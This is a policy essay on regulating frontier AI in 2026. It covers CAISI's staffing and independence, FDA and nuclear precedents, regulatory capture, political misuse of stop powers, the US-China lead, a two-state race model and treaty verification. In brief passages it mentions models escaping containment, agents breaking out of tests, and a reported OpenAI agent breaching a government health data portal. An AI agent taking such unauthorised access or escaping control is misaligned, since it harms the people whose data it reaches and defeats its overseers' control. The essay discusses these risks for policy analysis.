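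CAISI has become less independent during 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports of the change (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

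The administration has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, because a president who relies on the testers has reason both to fund them and to control what they publish.

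### How many testers the job takes

Anthropic and OpenAI released at least eight frontier models in 2026 (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), some only to selected customers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If the others release models as often as these two, the regulator would have about 20 models to test each year.

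With *N* models a year and *T* days for each test, the average number under test at any time is

*NT*/365.

Testing twenty models a year for 45 days each, the period in Senator Warner's bill, would mean an average of about 2.5 models under test at a time. If each test takes a team of 12, with three people each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the strength of the safeguards, the work would occupy an average of 30 people.

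But developers don't space out their releases to suit the regulator. If releases fall at random, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that more models need testing than there are teams to test them. The costs below use an estimate from IFP, a Washington think tank, that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year including overheads.

| Teams | Testers | Yearly cost of the posts | Share of the time with more models than teams |
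|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | $8.4 million | 45% |
| 3 | 36 | $12.6 million | 24% |
| 5 | 60 | $21 million | 4% |

If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on such posts, it could fund 28, enough for two teams. The real shortfall would probably be worse than the table shows, because rivals often release models within days of one another. If the law also required a test when a model first got broad access to its developer's own systems, the number of tests would double, and the regulator would need nine teams, or 108 testers, to keep shortfalls to less than 5% of the time.

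Running tests is also only part of the work. IFP puts the cost of developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its present tasks and $84 million to do them all. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. None of these figures covers the inspectors, investigators and lawyers that a regulator with binding powers would need, so the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte favours looks like a minimum.

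Computing power could limit a regulator more than salaries do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". IFP's method implies about $6 million a year for computing power in the $84 million version, or $300,000 for each of 20 models. If one long attempt by an agent costs $100, $300,000 buys 3,000 attempts. Even if the agent never failed in those attempts, the regulator could rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%.

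Recruitment is difficult because candidates can earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing he wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would let CAISI pay above the normal federal scale. It would also authorise $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI charge fees to large developers and auditors, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

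Fees would protect the regulator from a hostile budget committee. If five developers each had the hypothetical developer's $40 billion turnover, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million. Each would pay $20 million, less than five hours' turnover. The levy should not depend on how many models the regulator approves, because that would give it much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

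### What it has cost to say no to drugs and reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows what a regulator can achieve by refusing. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law let it start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. The next year, Congress required companies to wait for the agency's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

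OpenAI's June proposal shares a feature with the older law: a developer would have to submit its model for evaluation, but could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan points out that the requirement therefore binds developers only when CAISI has the capacity to keep up. With three teams, CAISI would be short-handed about a quarter of the time, and a developer could choose to submit its model in a busy month.

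The FDA also shows the harm that delay can do. By the 1980s, its reviews commonly took more than two years. In 1992, Congress let it charge fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review targets, which are now about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. Approval times roughly halved over the following decade. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency approved in this period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay had apparently added little safety, because applications were sitting in a queue.

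However, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. Some reviewers may have needed more time and felt unable to take it.

Nuclear licensing is slower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They were the first it had approved for construction since 1978 when it licensed them in 2012. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for the Commission's approval. Slowing demand for electricity and builders' cost overruns also contributed to the gap in approvals. But power companies burned more coal in those decades than they would have with more reactors, and the smoke caused deaths that weren't recorded in accident reports.

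Regulators have a reason to move too slowly. If they approve a product that kills people, Congress holds hearings, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

Neither timetable would suit frontier AI. If a 90-day delay costs the hypothetical developer $5 billion, or about $56 million a day, a ten-month review would cost it roughly $17 billion and a four-year review $81 billion. The safety team's estimate implies that a delay prevents $10 billion of harm on average, so a review of more than about 180 days would do more harm than good, even before counting customers' losses, unless the extra time reduced the risk further.

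Drug regulation has a faster procedure that may fit better. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects, and the trials start small. An AI regulator could let a developer release a model to a few hundred vetted customers after a short check, then to more as results came in. This would reduce the harm from delay, but it would not protect against a model that could escape from its first customer or from the developer.

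The FDA also has a reliable way to learn whether a drug works, since a company can give the drug to half of a group of patients and compare them with the other half. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until there is, an AI regulator can enforce rules about testing and record-keeping more confidently than it can declare a model safe.

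### Regulators that serve the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies want things that only the state can give them, above all the power to keep competitors out. They can organise to win these favours because a few firms share a large gain, while each customer loses too little to fight back.

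Suppose a licensing rule keeps out a start-up that would have taken 5% of the hypothetical developer's sales. The developer gains $2 billion a year. If customers together lose about as much and there are 100 million of them, each loses $20 a year. With so little at stake, customers will leave the hearings on the rule to the developer's lobbyists. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline into the market since its creation in 1938.

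Stigler's theory is the economic basis for FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's warning that safety rules can protect the largest companies from competition. But the theory does not show that capture is inevitable. Congress opened the airline industry to competition in 1978, despite opposition from most large airlines, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. Capture also requires companies in the industry to want the same thing, and AI companies disagree about whether a regulator should be able to block a model. Still, Stigler gives legislators good reason to assume that any power over entry will attract companies that want to misuse it.

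The usual answer is an exemption for small firms. The Great American AI Act's main duties would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This protects most start-ups, but Khan calls audits and tests a "tollbooth" that a growing company meets just as it reaches the frontier. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be about 0.1% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, but 10% for a company at the threshold.

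Funding the tests from the levy would remove most of that burden, since a company with $500 million in revenue would owe $250,000. Small companies could then take the same tests for dangerous capabilities as everyone else, instead of being exempt because of their size. Money can't fully solve the problem of delay, because a 45-day wait hurts a start-up with six months of cash more than it hurts a large company.

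Capture can also happen without lobbying, when a regulator learns how to do its job from the companies it oversees. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its test methods with developers. A ban on hiring from industry would prevent some of this influence, but it would make the regulator much worse at its job. According to UK AISI, its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A better rule would make recruits sell their shares, bar them from working on their former employer's models for a year or two, and stop them from taking a job at a company whose model they have just tested. A longer ban would be safer, but it would deter experts who want to serve only for a limited time.

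Khan recommends the usual American procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and explains its final decision. This makes it harder for a developer to rewrite a test in private. It does less to limit the influence that companies exert openly, because those that can afford to file 200 pages of technical comments are mostly the ones the rule would bind.

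A regulator's mission also matters. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, lists among the centre's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A safety inspector should not have that job, though it is a reasonable one for a trade official. The United States made the same mistake with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated. Congress divided those jobs in 1974, and it could likewise leave the promotion of American AI with the Commerce Department and move the inspectors to another department. Transformer reports that some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, State or War, among other options.

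### Officials who arrive after the technology

A legislature may take years to create a regulator, and the regulator may take years to write its rules. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents had to be reported. At 20 frontier models a year, 80 would reach the market during a similar delay. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee that UK AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

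Defenders of markets can fairly say that customers and insurers can change their minds without a vote. A late rule may also be worse than none if it forces companies to spend money on an outdated danger. But some duties need little new science. Within months of its creation, a regulator could require developers to keep training records and report escapes, then add harder tests as researchers develop them.

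Sequence matters most for pre-emption. If Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests exist, neither the states nor the federal government will be checking developers. The Great American AI Act's pre-emption clause would expire after three years, which gives Congress a reason to revisit the issue. But if CAISI needed two years to get ready, developers would face no working rules on model development for most of that time. It would be safer to let state laws stand until the federal regulator had shown that it could test every covered model on time.

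Expiry dates can also remove protections that work. A 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks expired in the autumn of 2025, and Congress had to revive it temporarily. Opponents need only 41 votes in the Senate to block the renewal of a law with an expiry date, so such a date suits an exceptional power, such as the emergency stop, better than a routine duty like incident reporting.

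### A government that uses the power for its own ends

The most serious objection is that a competent, quick regulator could still serve whoever is in office. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress designed mainly to counter foreign adversaries.

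The government had a reasonable argument that elected officials, rather than a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can also go elsewhere. But the designation went further by pressuring military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, a sum it could afford to lose. A regulator with the power to delay a new model for 90 days could cost the hypothetical developer $5 billion, 25 times as much. Fear of that loss could lead executives awaiting a decision on their next model to drop a limit on surveillance, or stop criticising the president, without any official asking them to.

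The administration put pressure on Anthropic without an AI regulator, using procurement law in February and export controls in June. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) cites a report that the June restrictions followed the dispute with the Pentagon, although that doesn't prove the dispute caused them. Transformer attributes the decision to block the models to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's own tests seem to have had little effect.

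Four safeguards would help, to different degrees:

- **Published reasons.** If a regulator has to publish its test results and explain its decision, officials will find it harder to disguise a grudge as a safety concern. They could still classify the evidence, so the law should require them to give the full version to a judge and to both parties in Congress.
- **Judicial review.** A federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in late March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. That took about a month. If shutting down a model already in use costs the hypothetical developer $5 billion for 45 days, a wrongful stop that lasted a month would cost it about $3 billion. An appeals court in Washington then declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case, so even a company with excellent lawyers got only part of what it wanted.
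- **Fixed terms.** Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. A similar board could not be replaced in a week, as CAISI's director was, if presidents respected its terms. But Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Commission in June 2025, and the Supreme Court that year repeatedly let him remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals.
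- **Expiry dates.** A stop order that lapses after a few weeks limits the damage from a bad decision. It does little about threats, which work before any order exists.

These safeguards work better against a government that punishes a company than against one that favours it. If officials approve a dangerous model because its developer is friendly with the president, the developer won't appeal, and other people may have no right to sue. In that case, publication is the main protection. Congress could also let state attorneys general challenge an approval, but it would have to limit these challenges to serious failures, because otherwise any state could delay any release.

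*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, calls on Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate that protects its work from political turnover. A mandate alone would not have saved Burns's job. It would do more if it separated the testers, who publish what they find, from the officials who decide whether to act, and required a judge to confirm any stop order within a week. A president would then need false test results, a willing official and a compliant court to punish a company, but would still need only a willing official to protect one.

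## Making limits hold across borders

The strongest practical objection to binding limits is that a national regulator can stop a model only where its orders have legal force. If the United States restrains its own developers, it may hand the lead in AI to China. And if a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no regulator can recall the copies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of this view. He says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use is for American labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a law that removed every danger from American models could still leave Americans less safe if it made American labs fall behind.

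### How much time the American lead buys

At the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, with a score of 58. The three leading open-weight models were all Chinese. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, by Xiaomi's account in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 just behind. MiMo-V2.6-Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 12 points but would have trailed the models that led the index earlier that month by only 7, so a single release can change the gap a great deal.

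A gap in index points doesn't translate neatly into months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some rules would use up this lead much faster than others. Suppose the lead is seven months, or about 210 days. A 45-day government test before each release would shorten it by 45 days only once, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. A rule that made developers wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next could shorten it by up to 60 days with every generation. At the full 60 days, the lead would be gone by the fourth generation if Chinese developers kept up their own pace.

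Chinese developers might not keep up their pace during an American delay, because some of their progress depends on American work. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from imitating American models, but if half did, a 60-day delay would narrow the American lead by only 30 days.

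Limiting public release also sacrifices less than the objection implies, because the developer still has the model and the American government can still use it for defence.

### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models weaken red lines against misuse more than red lines against loss of control. If a criminal can download a Chinese model that writes dangerous computer worms, blocking an American model with the same ability achieves little. But if an American developer's own agents break out of a test, the harm doesn't depend on what Chinese models can do, and an American rule on containment could prevent it.

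Even a red line against misuse can give defenders time. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. If open-weight models trailed it by the average seven months, criminals could have had an equivalent from about November, so defenders had until then to repair their software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The timing may be a coincidence, since Prime Minister Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports and the attackers may have used other models.

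A regulator has to act on domestic open-weight models before publication and assume that some users will strip out the safeguards. It can order hosting companies to take down foreign open-weight models and forbid businesses to use them, but these measures would inconvenience law-abiding users much more than criminals with their own hardware.

### A model of two states in a race

The rival-state objection rests on the assumption that a country always does better by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Most of the researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

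The model has four parameters:

- **The capability gap, Δ**, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage, *W***, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control, *C***, falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning, which the model sets at 1.
- **Technological uncertainty, *σ***, determines how far the outcome depends on luck instead of the capability gap.

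A state that races and wins has a probability *s* of keeping control. The paper sets *s* at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses eliminates the risk but gives up speed. It should pause when its rival has paused if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and should pause even when its rival is racing if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

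Here *Q* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* measures a racing state's speed advantage over a paused one. The formulas produce four outcomes, and the table gives the values of *C* that lead to each when the winner takes everything and luck matters little (*W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1).

| Outcome | What the states do | Evenly matched states | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
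|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

If two evenly matched states think losing control of AI would be five times as bad as winning the race would be good, they are in the Trust outcome, a stag hunt in which diplomacy and inspections could lead both to cooperate. If they think it would be only 1.5 times as bad, inspections would not be enough, because each would gain by breaking the agreement even if the other kept it.

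States can move from one outcome to another without changing their view of the danger. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states could sustain a pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about the race (*σ* = 0.2) would have about the same effect. Political rhetoric can have the opposite effect. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist, points out in The New Indian Express that Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" puts the winner's advantage at its maximum.

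Sinha also uses the model to criticise Amodei's plan to slow AI development while tightening chip controls on China. He argues that a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this, since the wider the gap, the worse the laggard must consider a catastrophe before it would agree to pause. But chip controls also make the laggard's race less dangerous. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the chance of catastrophe is about 5% when the leader would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, and 0.7% when it would have a 99% chance.

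### How far to trust the model

The model probably makes pausing look easier than it is. It ties the speed a state gives up by pausing to the risk it avoids, so a state that sees little danger also loses little time. But a one-year moratorium delays a state by a year whatever the risk. If the risk from racing were 1% instead of 15% and the speed lost stayed the same, evenly matched states would agree to pause only if *C* exceeded 38. People who want to race often dispute the 15%, and the paper gives them little reason to change their minds.

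In the model, a pause also only delays superintelligence, and one of the states still wins later with no risk. A government would value a pause less if it expected a moratorium to last forever or doubted that more time would make the technology safe.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: there are only two states, each chooses once, and the race ends when one wins. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) avoids the single choice by modelling the race between the US and China as a series of interactions. Domestic politics also matters, because a president facing an election may put less weight on a distant catastrophe than the country should.

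The preprint also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year. But Trump revoked the order in 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the researchers' summary from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, says that whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold is a separate question. The preprint's more modest claim that racing isn't always in a state's interest is convincing, so a legislator can't assume that every agreement would collapse.

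### What a country can do alone

A country can set conditions for access to its market. EU law applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. This gives the EU influence over American companies with many European customers, but much less over a Chinese company that earns little there. The law also doesn't cover a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own research.

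The United States can also restrict chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that the supply chain is easy to control because it depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips.

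American policy on these chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. Together, those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, which takes about 7 million chip-hours, in about eight hours. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China.

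On 16 November, the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping get restricted chips to China. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

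Chip controls have a drawback for anyone who also wants an agreement. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few H200s because they are trying to build their own chip industry, though he thinks they are many years behind. The more chips China makes for itself, the less others will be able to learn about its computing power from Western manufacturers' sales records.

Rules for *domestic data centres* are the most dependable because officials can enter the buildings. A government can require owners to identify their customers, report large training runs and keep records. These rules also help enforce export controls, since a foreign developer that can't buy chips may try to rent them.

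None of these measures can make China limit its own developers. That requires an agreement, and each side would want to know whether the other was keeping it.

### What outsiders can see

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but without inspectors they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Testing moved underground and continued for decades.

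Sinha uses the treaty to criticise Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei models his proposal on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

| What an agreement might limit | Can outsiders check it? | How a country might cheat |
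|---|---|---|
| Imports of advanced chips | Mostly, from makers' records | Smuggling, front companies |
| Size of data centres | Yes, by satellite | Many smaller sites |
| Size of training runs | Only with inspectors or devices on the chips | Splitting a run, disguising it as ordinary use |
| AI's part in AI research | Only with deep access to the company | Naming people as nominal leaders |
| AI's part in military decisions | Hardly at all | Officers who approve whatever the system suggests |

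Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to track the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Smaller sites would be much harder to identify. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the 10,000 chips needed for a 29-day run of 10^25 operations would draw 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. A run 100 times larger over the same period would need a million chips and 1.4 gigawatts, which would be very hard to hide. A treaty that relied on satellites would therefore need a much higher threshold than a national law that inspectors can enforce.

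The speed of detection matters as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two powers that have agreed not to race. If the other side detects a breach quickly, the first to cheat has little more than a 50% chance of winning the race that follows, but a slow response raises its chances. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, then cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning exceeds 59%. Inspections could therefore deter cheating even if they took a few weeks to discover a breach, as long as a few weeks' head start was not decisive.

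### Where international efforts stand in December 2026

Governments have less than a month left to reach the agreement that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought by the end of 2026. The campaign had more than 200 prominent signatories when it launched at the UN in September 2025, but that same week the American government told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

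The UN has concentrated on study and discussion. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose rules on a country or inspect a data centre, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and the first talks took place in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.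 Bessent said before the next summit that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The US and Chinese presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" of the phrase, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology.

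Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Xi and Biden agreed on something similar for nuclear weapons in 2024. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check that the other complied. The understanding may still hold for nuclear launches, because neither side gains much by letting software start a nuclear war. It is less likely to hold for drones, where a faster decision could win a battle.

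The incident channel may be more useful, but it depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the US and China would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*. Incidents already cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. No US federal law requires a developer to report such a breach, so the US government might not learn of an incident it had promised to tell China about.

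Britain hopes for a broader agreement, and Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, with commitments on human control, transparency, independent assessment and public benefit. His government is putting this ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. The United States, which hosts this month's G20 summit in Miami, planned to ask members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

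### Whether a treaty should ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want to go much further. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Miotti argues for an international ban because nobody knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He says a country would gain nothing by building such a system, because the system could overpower that country's government as easily as a rival's.

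Miotti would start with a ban in the United States, followed by an international agreement, which countries would verify by tracking chips and data centres. Members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway. He thinks the treaty is urgent because, as algorithms and chips improve, building superintelligence may require so few resources that outsiders can no longer detect a project.

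That last argument also supports the view that a ban would fail. If monitoring works only while superintelligence requires enormous data centres, it may stop working within years, and the treaty would have to set ever lower limits on ordinary computing as the computing needed fell. Negotiators would also have to define superintelligence by something inspectors could observe before it existed. A single undetected breach could cause the catastrophe.

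Miotti compares the proposal to nuclear non-proliferation and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ban on superintelligence has to prevent countries from building it, not just using it. Four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, there would probably be more nuclear powers without the treaty, and a ban that delayed superintelligence by ten years would give researchers that time to learn how to control it.

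The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared during test-ban talks. The Americans detected the explosions, but if China secretly resumed a banned training run, the United States might not find out until the model was finished.

A country can reduce this danger by making the limits that would slow its developers most conditional on other countries adopting them too. Congress could require testing, incident reports and secure containment immediately, since these reduce the American lead only slightly. It could also pass a law capping the size of training runs, with the cap taking effect only once China accepted the same cap and let inspectors in. China could block the cap by refusing, but American developers would still have to meet the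 other requirements.
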